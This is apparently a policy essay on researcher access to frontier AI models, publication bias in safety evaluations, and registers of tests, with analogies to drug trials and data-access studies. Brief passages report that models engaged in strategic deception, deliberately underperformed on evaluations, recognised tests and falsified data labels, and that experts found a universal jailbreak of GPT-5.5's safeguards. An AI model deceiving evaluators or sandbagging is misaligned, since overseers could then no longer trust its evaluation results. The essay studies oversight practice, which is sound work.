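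Leaks become more likely as more teams get sensitive access. Suppose each team independently had a 1% chance of leaking something serious in a year. The chance of at least one leak would be about 18% with 20 teams and 87% with 200. The 1% is invented, but the calculation shows why a developer might accept thousands of API users and give only a few people access to the weights. It doesn't justify refusing credits for a model that anyone can pay to use.

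Unskilled testers are a less obvious problem. They may raise false alarms that the developer's staff have to investigate, and a developer could advertise that hundreds of teams had found nothing even if the teams' tests were weak. The remedy for the second problem, as with any null result, is to disclose each team's methods and access.

Excluding people who lack the usual credentials also has a drawback, since they may know things that the developer's staff don't. Longpre and colleagues list weaknesses that outsiders found in released systems, including safeguards that failed in languages with little training data. It is also practical to have large numbers of people test models under controlled conditions. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023, 2,244 people tested models from several companies on secure laptops, through accounts that wouldn't be banned for harmful prompts. The attendance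 figure doesn't measure how much the testers found.

### Ways to admit more people safely

Developers could match the amount of vetting to the depth of access, with light checks for API users and strict ones for people who examine a model's internal activity. Charnock and colleagues propose access levels that could serve as a starting point, but they leave open what level of risk would justify deeper access. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that secure testing systems can allow meaningful scrutiny with little loss of security, but acknowledges that companies and evaluators haven't yet built all that is technically possible. A system of levels could also exclude outsiders in practice if every unaffiliated team stayed at the lowest one.

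An independent body could select the applicants. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities and nonprofits approve their own researchers, using API keys that the developer can trace to each organisation. The organisation would be responsible for any misuse, so the developer would have far fewer people to vet. But Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a company could still choose only friendly organisations. A researcher with no institution would also still need someone to vouch for them.

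Harrington and Vermeulen favour an independent body and think a legal requirement may be necessary. They discuss an earlier proposal for a review board that would recommend projects but leave the final decision to the developer. This would create a record of the recommendations the developer rejected, but wouldn't guarantee anyone access. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act allows large social media platforms to refuse vetted researchers' requests for data only if the platform doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or confidential information. A similar rule for AI would require developers who refuse access to give a reason that others could check.

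The third proposal, a safe harbour, protects people who do research in good faith and follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues divide it into a legal promise and a technical one. The company would promise not to sue researchers for breaking its terms or getting around its technical protections. It would also promise to make reasonable efforts not to suspend their accounts, and to restore any suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would avoid harming users, report flaws promptly and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

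The legal safe harbour has a practical advantage over vetting, because nobody has to decide in advance who counts as a researcher. Protection depends on how people behave, so a criminal who broke the rules would get none. How well it protects researchers depends largely on who judges whether they acted in good faith. In 2024, Anthropic and Meta reserved that decision for themselves, so either company could withdraw protection from a researcher who had embarrassed it. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to cover academic research on model safety after seeing an early draft of the proposal.

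Keeping accounts open is harder, since a company has to react to suspicious activity before it knows who is responsible. OpenAI's 2026 terms provide part of what Longpre and colleagues wanted by letting suspended researchers appeal, but the terms don't promise an independent reviewer. No company's safe harbour can protect anyone from criminal prosecution, and producing some kinds of image is illegal whatever the purpose. A safe harbour also wouldn't widen access before release, because Longpre and colleagues designed it for models that are already public.

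### People who never applied

Discouraging applications can make a programme's acceptance rate look better. In the invented example, the developer accepted 20 of 420 teams, or 4.8%. If 220 of the unsuccessful teams had heard that applying was pointless and stayed away, it would have accepted 20 of 200, or 10%, without admitting any more teams.

Interviews can also miss researchers who were put off safety work by legal worries or lack of access. Longpre and colleagues say their evidence leaves these people out because it comes from researchers who chose to do safety work. Bucknall and Trager found some abandoned projects, but their 12 interviews are too few to show how common these were.

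A better survey would start from a list that no developer controls, such as everyone who published on AI security or safety in the past three years. It would ask them whether they had considered testing a closed model, whether they had applied for access, and what stopped them if they hadn't. Surveys can reach people who gave up. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 news report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying the social network X because they feared Elon Musk might sue them. Even this survey would miss students who chose another subject because they never expected to get access.

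## Publication records: null results, redactions and unfinished tests

Readers can learn from a missing result only if they know that the test took place. Researchers in medicine and psychology have estimated how many results are missing from their journals, but to do so they needed a set of studies defined before the results came in.

### The missing antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must report all its mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA receives the plan for each trial before the trial starts, so the company can't later hide the trial or change what it was meant to measure. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues searched for a journal article matching each of the 74 trials in the FDA's files on 12 antidepressants.

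| FDA's verdict on the trial | Published with the same verdict | Published as if positive | Not published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) seemed to show that the drug worked. The FDA judged that only 38 of all 74 trials (51%) showed this. The articles also made the drugs look 32% more effective on average than the full data did.

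Eleven of the 33 misreported negative trials were published in journals, so checking only whether an article existed would have missed them. Turner and colleagues could detect them because the FDA's files recorded each trial's original question as well as its existence. They couldn't tell whether the companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. All 15 positive trials appeared in journals. Of the 15 negative ones, seven were reported accurately (47%, up from about a tenth for the older drugs), six didn't appear, and two appeared only in a joint article that presented them as positive. In the meantime, journals had begun to require advance registration, and a 2007 law had made it compulsory for many trials. Turner and colleagues think these changes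 played a major role in the improvement, but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have been enough to cause it. They also note that the US government had left more than $5 billion in fines under that law uncollected.

The size of the problem varies even between similar drugs. *Publication Bias in Antipsychotic Trials* used the same method and found that 4 of 24 trials were unpublished. None of the four favoured the company's drug, but there were too few trials to establish a link between a trial's result and its publication. The antidepressant figures are therefore no basis for estimating what share of AI evaluations is missing from the published record.

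### Studies accepted before anyone knew the result

Some psychology journals accept studies based on their question and method, before the researchers have any results. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel and colleagues compared 71 of these studies, known as registered reports, with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis tested in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

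Publication bias is a plausible reason for much of the gap, but not the only possible one. Researchers may analyse data more flexibly when no journal has approved their plan. They may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt.

Scheel's *Positive result rates in psychology* also describes a warning sign that doesn't require a list. Psychology studies are notorious for being too small to detect the effects they look for. If a typical study had a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, only about half the studies would succeed even if every hypothesis were true. A success rate of 96% would then mean that results were missing or that researchers had found effects that weren't there. The same check would be hard in AI safety because evaluators rarely know their tests' detection rates.

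### Missing alarms and missing nulls

Null results in AI safety usually suit the developer, as they suited Meta in its election studies. So the equivalent of the 22 unpublished drug trials would be tests that found a danger.

Null results can also go unpublished. A paper showing that a model lied is more striking than one showing that it behaved well, and journals may prefer it. Some alarming results even suit developers, since a model too dangerous to release sounds very capable. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) quotes remarks about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called fear-based marketing probably the most effective way for a company to justify keeping control of AI to itself. Altman runs Anthropic's main rival, so his remarks are weak evidence about Anthropic's motives, but any developer has this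 incentive.

The direction of publication bias depends on who decides what to publish. Suppose that 40 of 100 tests found danger. A developer that published 95% of the null results and 40% of the findings of danger would release 57 null results and 16 findings of danger, so 22% of its published tests would show danger. Journals that reversed those percentages would publish 24 null results and 38 findings of danger, so 61% would show danger. Readers of both sets couldn't work out the true figure of 40% unless they knew how each set had been selected.

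### What lists AI evaluation has

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish an annual index that is the most systematic record of what AI companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering their data, their models and how people use them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

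Changes in the index may explain part of that fall. The 2025 edition added new indicators and companies, and the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the companies. But six companies that appeared in both editions also scored lower, by between 2 points (Amazon) and 37 points (Mistral), and some companies stopped disclosing facts they had published before.

Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish the results of safety tests but seldom describe their methods in enough detail for anyone to repeat the tests. Only some companies let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions.

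The index can't show which results are missing, because it scores what companies disclose and doesn't start from a list of the tests they ran. A company that ran ten tests and described the five most flattering in detail could score as well as one that ran five and described them all.

Some evaluators keep their own records. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page has 18 entries for its contributions to system cards, the documents that developers publish with their models. The entries run from August 2024 to October 2026, and 13 are for OpenAI. Several are clearly unfavourable, so developers evidently don't suppress every bad result. For example, Apollo found that an early version of Claude Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied.

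However, Apollo's list groups these tests under "System cards", so it isn't an independent record of every test Apollo ran. If a developer had left Apollo's findings out of its system card altogether, the test might not be on the list either. A list could reveal such an omission only if it included each test before the test began, as the protocol drafted by Carro and colleagues is meant to allow.

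A government that tested every leading model before release could keep files like the FDA's. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for such testing in August 2026 but didn't publish it, and that only a few companies had seen it. Press reports suggested that it covered models with "state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks" without clearly defining either term, so outsiders couldn't tell which models the government should have tested.

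Critics on both sides of the regulation debate objected. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who is sceptical of regulation, accepted that the government might have good reason to classify its test questions but saw no good reason to hide how the programme works. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours regulation, thought outsiders had to know the rules to hold companies to them. One think tank filed freedom of information requests, and a group of Democratic senators demanded access.

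The framework may also lead to more unfinished tests. It reportedly encourages companies to share a model with the government as close to release as possible, which would leave testers little time to follow up a surprising result.

### How system cards summarise outside tests

When evaluators don't publish their own reports, readers depend on the developer's summary. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes two outside assessments of the model's biological abilities and discloses much more about one than the other.

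SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested two pre-release versions over eight days in April with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. The later version beat human experts on knowledge tests. On one test of practical tasks, the model refused so often that SecureBio could analyse only part of its performance. SecureBio didn't systematically test whether users could get round the safeguards. It planned to rerun its tests on the released model, which differed slightly. Readers of the summary can tell the favourable, unfavourable and inconclusive results apart.

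The US government's testing centre, CAISI, gets much less space. It examined whether GPT-5.5 could help biology experts in scenarios relevant to national security. Its testing "did not indicate a broad increase" in this ability over a version of GPT-5 trained to be helpful without refusing. The summary doesn't give the number of tests, how long they took or how large an increase they could have detected. The result also doesn't rule out a narrow increase, or a broad one that had already happened with GPT-5. It is therefore weak evidence, but OpenAI didn't use it to relax its safeguards. The company had already classed GPT-5.5 as having high biological capability and applied the protections that its rules require.

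Two truthful summaries of the same test can also give different impressions if each omits some of the findings. Charnock and colleagues' account of Apollo's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports low rates of deception and a concern that the model had recognised the tests. Apollo's list mentions evidence that the model deliberately underperformed and that it strongly recognised tests, but not the low rates of deception.

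Inconclusive results are easy to mistake for good news. In September 2026 Apollo reported that GPT-6 Astra had falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but concluded that Astra's low rates were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. In 41–51% of samples the model said that it might be in a test, and Apollo had only three days with it. Seven months earlier Apollo had declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Neither outcome would fit in a record that allowed only "passed" and "failed".

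### A null result published in full

Readers can learn much more from a null result when they have the whole record, as one randomised trial shows. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that could also be misused. They registered the trial before it began. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

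The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain the difference.

The uncertainty was large because few people succeeded. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The data were therefore compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

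A null result from a test with that detection rate isn't very reassuring. Assuming the usual 5% rate of false alarms, a reader who had thought there was a 20% chance that AI doubled the odds should lower that to about 14% after learning only that the result wasn't statistically significant.

The other findings leaned towards a modest benefit from AI:

- Success rates were higher with AI on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was 68.8% against 55.3%, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap on that task was 79.7% against 62.5%, and it was significant.
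- People with AI were more likely to get through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.
- A statistical model that pooled all five tasks put the success rate on a typical task at 1.42 times the rate without AI, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

The paper reports both the main result, which a developer could quote as reassurance, and the 21 steps, which a campaigner could quote as cause for alarm. Readers can check either claim because both results are there and the paper says the pooled analysis was added later. It also discloses that the team changed the success threshold for one core task after the trial, but before learning who had used AI. Readers can't easily judge a change like that unless the original plan is on record.

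Publication still needed approval from an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts, who considered the risks of publishing. Two funders each had one representative on the board, and one of those funders was the Frontier Model Forum, whose members sell the models. There is no sign that this affected the paper. If the board had refused, outsiders able to see the registration could have learned from it that a trial had gone unpublished.

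The participants mostly used models that are now more than a year out of date, and many people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. More practised users with newer models might do better, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

### The safeguards that nobody outside could confirm

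The release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 left a more important test unfinished. The UK AI Security Institute rated it the world's most capable model on individual hacking tasks. OpenAI nevertheless released a version to the public, relying on safeguards to refuse dangerous requests from anyone it hadn't vetted.

The institute also tested those safeguards, and Transformer reports that the institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method of bypassing them on many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that outside testers working for it had confirmed the final version blocked all verified high-severity jailbreaks for hacking. But the institute couldn't properly test the final version to verify this.

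Any record therefore needs separate entries for three results. The institute's first test was unfavourable. The tests OpenAI commissioned were favourable, although blocking the jailbreaks testers have verified doesn't show how long an expert would need to find a new one. The institute's second test was inconclusive.

Leaving out any of these would mislead readers. They wouldn't know that the safeguards had ever failed if the first were missing, and they might assume that the institute had approved the repair if the third were. Transformer's Shakeel Hashim concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, though he granted that the new safeguards might work and that OpenAI also monitors accounts and bans suspicious users. His conclusion seems fair, because the failed check removed the best chance of independent evidence that the repair worked, even though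 it isn't evidence that the repair failed.

In this case, the public learned that the check was incomplete. The institute is a government body with its own publication channel. A private evaluator might not have been able to tell anyone if its contract gave the developer a redaction right, meaning the power to have material removed from the report.

### What can stay secret

Detailed tests for biological weapons are even riskier to publish than jailbreaks, since a good test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain some of the steps for building one. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) accept this risk and propose that the strength of a claim should depend on how much its authors let others check. Papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, would have to list each claim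 that a model is safe enough and assign it to one of three tiers.

| Tier | When it applies | What the public gets | What the claim can support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | Publication adds no serious risk | Test prompts, code, scoring rules and exact model version | An ordinary scientific conclusion |
| Controlled | Publication would be risky, but trusted reviewers can see the material | Summary of methods and results, reasons for each redaction, and the reviewers' statement | A strong but qualified conclusion |
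| Claim-restricted | Even confidential review isn't feasible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only, not a decision to release a model |

The third tier is the most useful part of the proposal. A developer could still keep a test completely secret but could no longer cite that test as proof that a model is below a danger threshold. Vishwarupe and colleagues compare the second tier to medical ethics boards, which examine patients' data without releasing it, and to the teams that review software flaws before anyone announces them.

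Vishwarupe and colleagues answer several objections. Reviewers might be too close to the companies, so the panel would exclude anyone who had worked with the authors in the previous five years. Companies might stop submitting papers, but Vishwarupe and colleagues expect them to want the prestige of peer review. The second answer is less convincing, because OpenAI put its safety claims about GPT-5.5 in a system card on its own website, where no conference rule applies. The panel would also start with at most five papers a year.

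Another gap in the proposal is that authors would list the claims in their paper rather than the tests they ran, so a company could comply fully and still leave out a test that went badly. Catching that omission would require a register as well.

A register can work with very little information. Four facts are enough to let outsiders count the missing results, and none of them need include a working attack. The entries for the UK institute's two tests of GPT-5.5's safeguards could have looked like this:

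| Fact | First test | Second test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| That the test happened | The institute tested the safeguards before release | The institute tried to test the final version |
| Its question | Can experts find a universal jailbreak? | Do the repaired safeguards hold? |
| Its outcome | Unfavourable: yes, in six hours | Inconclusive, with the reason |
| What was removed | The wording of the jailbreak | Nothing |

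The evaluator should fill in the outcome, because a developer could otherwise describe an alarming result as inconclusive. If material was removed, the entry should state what kind and who asked for its removal, because "details removed for security" could mean one line of code or an entire finding.

These facts don't show how good a test was. CAISI's null result on GPT-5.5 nearly meets the minimum, but readers still can't tell how large an increase the test could have detected.

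If publishing a test's outcome would help attackers, the register could list the test and the question it addressed but withhold the outcome until a fixed date. Evaluators would have to withhold good and bad results alike, because if they withheld only bad ones, readers could infer that any withheld result was bad.

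## Before-and-after studies: what changed when access was loosened or tightened

A register can show what evaluators learned under the existing rules, but not what they would have learned under looser ones. If a research tool becomes easier to get on a known date, researchers can sometimes find out by comparing the work done before and after that date.

Before-and-after studies also need a similar field where the rules stayed the same, because output changes for other reasons too. Suppose a field publishes 100 papers a year before the change and 150 after it, while a similar field grows from 200 to 240. The second field grew by 20%, so the first would probably have reached 120 anyway, and the new rules account for the other 30 papers. Economists call this a difference-in-differences design.

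The design assumes that both fields would have grown at the same rate without the change. Researchers can check whether the fields grew at the same rate before the change, but not whether they would have continued to. The estimate will be wrong if something else affected only one field at the same time. It will be too high if people left the comparison field for the newly opened one, because each move adds to one field and subtracts from the other.

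### Cheaper mice and satellite images

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two methods of engineering laboratory mice, Cre-lox and Onco. Scientists needed costly licences and had to report their progress to DuPont every year, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements that replaced these terms with a one-page form and a small fee. Access to mice made by other methods didn't change.

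*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009), the draft of a paper published in 2016, followed 2,171 types of mice. The agreements covered 130 of them. Scientists who use an engineered mouse normally cite the article that first described it, so citations give a rough count of use. Yearly citations to the 130 mice rose by 30% relative to the others. The table shows how much of the growth came from newcomers.

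| What the citing papers had | New to that mouse | Already linked to that mouse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Senior author | +38% | +13% (could be chance) |
| Institution | +27% | +13% |
| Topic keywords | +26% | Slight fall (could be chance) |
| Journal | +38% | +20% |

Some scientists may have switched from the comparison mice, which would exaggerate the effect. But the comparison group was almost 16 times as large, so it could have lost only a small share of its users this way.

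The two agreements also removed different obstacles. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get, and easing access to them more than doubled their citations in basic research journals, though the exact size of this effect is uncertain because the result rests on only 28 mice. Scientists could already get Onco mice, but DuPont claimed rights over later discoveries made with them. Ending those claims raised citations in applied journals by 57% and had no clear effect on basic research. The terms of access can therefore restrict research even when nobody is refused.

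A second study, *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science* (Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, 2020), analysed about 24,000 publications that used or mentioned Landsat, the US programme that has photographed the Earth from space since 1972. A private company ran Landsat from 1985, charged $4,400 an image and banned buyers from sharing them. In 1995 the government took it back, cut the price to $2,500 and let scientists share images freely.

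The new terms applied everywhere, so there was no unaffected region to compare against. Nagaraj and colleagues instead compared places that had many clear images with places where clouds and technical faults had left far fewer, because cheaper images should matter most where there are many to buy. After 1995, the number of papers on places with many clear images roughly tripled relative to the rest, and the number of highly cited papers rose about sixfold, though from a very low base. The study can't separate the effect of the lower price from that of free sharing.

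Growth came mostly from universities outside the world's top 50 and from poorer countries. Papers by newcomers introduced 3,982 places that no Landsat study had covered, compared with 1,965 in papers by earlier users. Newcomers' abstracts also averaged 2.49 previously unused words, against 1.73 for earlier users. One cluster of new words concerned a freshwater snail that spreads disease in China, a subject that Western scientists might have ignored. The figures on newcomers and topics are weaker evidence than the figures on output, because they don't compare well-photographed places with the rest, and scientists from poorer countries were entering many fields in the 1990s anyway.

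### More secure rooms for Census records

The mouse and Landsat restrictions protected income, but the US Census Bureau restricts its detailed records on people and firms to protect their privacy. Its situation is therefore closer to that of a developer guarding a dangerous model. Researchers must get their projects approved, pass security checks and swear an oath of confidentiality. They then work in a secure room with cameras and a Census employee on site, and officials review their results before anything leaves the room.

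Between 1994 and 2019 the Bureau and its partners opened 31 of these rooms around the country without relaxing the rules. In *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023) studied 10,060 economists who work with data, comparing those whose university gained a room with those whose university didn't. The timing of the openings depended partly on chance and geography. Stanford, for instance, waited until 2010 because Berkeley already had a room nearby.

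For every 1,000 economists, having a room on campus for using the confidential data led to about six more papers a year based on that data, on top of an average of five. It also led to about 23 more papers in leading journals, on top of an average of 126. Government reports and other policy documents also cited the economists' work more often.

Six extra papers can't directly account for 23. When Nagaraj and Tranchero excluded everyone who had used the data, the gains shrank by only about a quarter. They think the other economists learned from colleagues' findings and methods. Theoretical economists, who had little use for the data, gained nothing, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that universities with a new room were improving in other ways. The gains were also confined to economists who cited research based on the data, but this is weaker support because people who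 publish more also cite more. If Nagaraj and Tranchero are right, counting only the people admitted to an AI access programme would understate its value.

Opening more rooms helped newcomers less. *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research* (Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero, 2026) identified 589 papers that used the data. Of these, 59% had an author who had already published in one of the top five economics journals, compared with 38% of other papers. One administrator said an hour's commute was enough to stop a researcher from applying. Most users more than five miles from a room had outside funding, which could pay for an assistant to make the journey.

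The effect on variety was also smaller than in the other two cases. Economists with a room on campus became 9% more likely to work on subjects that the Census data suited, but their work on subjects new to them showed no statistically significant rise.

### Tighter rules for anthrax and Ebola

After the attacks of 2001, the United States passed two laws that tightened control of pathogens that could be used as weapons. Laboratories had to vet staff, guard samples and document every transfer. Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University led a study of what happened to research on anthrax and Ebola.

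Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research* reports that scientists published an average of 17 anthrax papers per $1 million of funding before 2002 and three afterwards. Graber's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* reports a fall from 14 to 6 for Ebola. Some researchers told Casman that paperwork had doubled the time their work took. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army laboratory, said she got clearance for the most secure area in about a month in 1998. By the time she spoke, new staff were waiting six to nine months just to enter the less secure laboratory where they train for it.

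The drop in papers per dollar doesn't show how much harm the laws did, because the government greatly increased funding at the same time. If funding had grown tenfold and the number of papers had doubled, papers per dollar would have fallen by 80% even without new laws. Much of the money went on guards, cameras and walls, which were a cost of the rules, but spending on new laboratories and equipment would also have lowered the ratio.

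Other measures were more encouraging. The total number of papers rose, new authors joined the field faster, and research did not become concentrated in a few institutions. However, authors also left faster, which didn't happen among scientists studying *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that Casman's team used for comparison. Collaboration with foreign scientists grew for Ebola but shrank for anthrax projects that didn't involve live, virulent bacteria, so the laws may have discouraged some of the safest work. The team didn't track the variety of research topics.

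### The harm that nobody counted

All four studies measured research in detail, but only one measured a harm that the restriction was supposed to prevent.

| Restriction | Harm that looser rules might cause | What the researchers measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patented mice | Fewer new mice, because inventors earn less | The creation of new mice, which did not fall |
| Landsat images | Less income to run the programme | No harm |
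| Census records | Exposure of private information | Running costs, but not breaches of privacy |
| Anthrax and Ebola | Theft, accidents and attacks | No security benefit from the tighter rules |

The finding about new mice comes from the published version of *Of Mice and Academics* (2016). It addresses a concern about incentives, not safety. The restrictions on Census records and pathogens are the most similar to those on AI models, but the studies of them leave out the main reason for each restriction.

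Nagaraj and Tranchero estimated that each Census room costs up to $185,000 a year to run and valued an extra paper in a leading journal at about $27,000. On those figures, a room shared by four or five universities pays for itself. The calculation doesn't account for leaks of tax records, and a single serious one could reverse the result.

Tight rules can also cause harm. *Pathogen Security*, an article on the US controls, cites a warning by the scientists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman that the controls might hinder work on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable. A full assessment would have to count delays to vaccines as well as thefts prevented.

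### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 was the first well-known attempt to restrict a language model for safety reasons. The model is trivial by current standards, but it could write several paragraphs of passable English. OpenAI announced it in February but withheld the full version, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. The company published a small version with 124 million weights straight away, larger ones in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November.

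Meanwhile, OpenAI shared the model with outside partners. Researchers at Cornell University studied whether people believed its text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how extremists might use it. Teams at the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin studied bias and how to detect machine-written text. In Cornell's survey, people rated the full version's credibility at about 6.9 out of 10, against 6.7 for the version half its size. The small gap suggested releasing the full version would add little danger.

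In August, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own full-sized copy of OpenAI's model, trained on similar data with about $50,000 worth of computing. Anyone who wanted to misuse the model and was able to use the copy no longer had to wait for OpenAI, so the delay held them back for at most about six months.

When OpenAI released the full version, it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That could mean the delay was needless or that it worked, since the public had only the smaller versions for most of those nine months. Misuse was also hard to spot, because a successful fake looks like ordinary writing. If there had been ten cases, and outsiders had a 10% chance of noticing each one, there would have been a 35% chance that they missed all ten.

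The lack of misuse also doesn't show that the delay helped. OpenAI used the time to build a detector that caught about 95% of the full version's text. Outsiders might have built a better one sooner if the model had been available to all of them, but nobody made that comparison. Misuse after August, when a full-sized copy was public, would be better evidence about the danger, if somebody was looking for it systematically.

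### What a fair comparison needs

The fourth test is whether a less restrictive alternative would have produced more knowledge at no greater risk. Applying it requires a feasible alternative, estimates of the extra knowledge and the extra risk, and a date for repeating the comparison.

A different access arrangement is easiest to defend if someone already runs something like it. Some northern European countries let approved researchers analyse confidential records remotely, over secure connections or on devices that check users' identity biometrically. The US Census Bureau began a pilot of remote access in 2019. An AI developer that gives five teams a week with an unreleased model could try giving the same teams a month, or admitting 20 more teams on the same terms, and compare the results. Testing one change at a time would show which restriction caused any difference.

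The extra knowledge should be measured by counting the dangers that the existing teams missed, graded for severity by people who don't know which team found them. Counting papers works poorly because 20 new teams could publish 20 reports of the same flaw. The new teams may also be better or worse than the old ones. If more qualified teams apply than the developer can admit, it could choose among them by lot and compare the winners with the losers, as long as the losers also test the model under the existing rules. This would estimate the effect of access more reliably than any of the four studies. It might still understate the benefit, since the Census results suggest that people without access learn from those who have it. The measures of inclusion described earlier would show separately whether the places went to newcomers.

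The extra risk from wider access is only the harm that attackers couldn't already do by other means. Suppose that 30 of 100 simulated attackers succeed using open models, search engines and ordinary paid accounts, and 34 succeed when they also have notes leaked by an evaluator. The leak adds four successes, but a developer without a baseline could blame wider access for all 34.

Supporters of openness can also misuse this subtraction. If each new arrangement adds four successes and then becomes part of the baseline for the next, ten steps that each look harmless would raise the total from 30 to 70. A study should therefore report both the total and the increase, and keep one early baseline for reference.

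A review date matters because openly available models keep improving. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models were 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, so a restriction that prevents harm in January may prevent very little by December. The benefits of access take longer to appear. Citations to the newly opened mice were 22% higher in the first three years after an initial adjustment period, and 43% higher after that. The gains from the Census rooms took three to five years to level off. AI researchers publish faster, but a developer that judged a programme after three months would probably still see its drawbacks before most of its benefits. It would make sense to review the risk every few months and the knowledge gained after a year or two, with an extra review whenever the model's status changes, as it did when a general release followed Claude Mythos Preview.

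### Rare catastrophes

Defenders of tight restrictions can object that none of this would reveal the harm they fear most. A programme could run for years without incident and then leak something that helps kill thousands of people.

Suppose 200 teams have deep access for five years without a serious incident. After those 1,000 team-years, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.3% per team per year, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, the 200 teams would have a 45% chance of at least one serious incident in the following year. A clean record of that length is therefore reassuring about common accidents but is little evidence about rare ones.

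Near misses are more common than catastrophes, so they provide more data. A developer could count stolen passwords, accounts left open after a project ended, and attempts to copy files without permission. If these rise sharply when more teams join, the risk of a catastrophe has probably risen too. But nobody knows how many stolen passwords correspond to one catastrophe, and the most capable thieves may not cause any near misses.

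The same lack of data also weakens the case for restriction. Years without a catastrophe under tight rules don't show that the rules prevented one. Evaluators with too little access could miss a danger that later causes a catastrophe, so a cautious policy has to count that risk as well as the risk of leaks.

Rough estimates can at least show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a flaw that would cause a catastrophe, and that wider access would raise evaluators' chance of finding it in time from 50% to 60%. If the developer would fix any flaw the evaluators found, wider access would have a 0.1% chance of preventing a catastrophe. It would therefore be worthwhile if it added less than a 0.1% chance of an equally bad leak. The clean record of 200 teams can't show whether the added risk is that low, so the decision would depend on expert judgement about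 who might attack, what they could steal and how much it would help them.

The objection is strongest for access to the weights of the most capable models, because theft can't be undone, and much weaker for research accounts on a model that is already on sale with the same safeguards.

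## Case report: Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. Over the next six months, the company loosened the restriction in stages and published running totals of the software flaws its models had found. Outsiders can therefore apply all four tests to this case, at least in part.

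### The restriction and how it loosened

Anthropic gave its reasons in the 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). It believed that models like Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. It expected these abilities to spread soon and wanted the defenders of important software to have them first.

Eleven partners joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use and promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and any fixes it could disclose. It had no plans to release Mythos Preview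 to everyone, but hoped to release equally capable models once it could block their most dangerous outputs.

| Date in 2026 | Who could use the model |
| --- | --- |
| 7 April | About 50 organisations get Mythos Preview |
| Early June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries |
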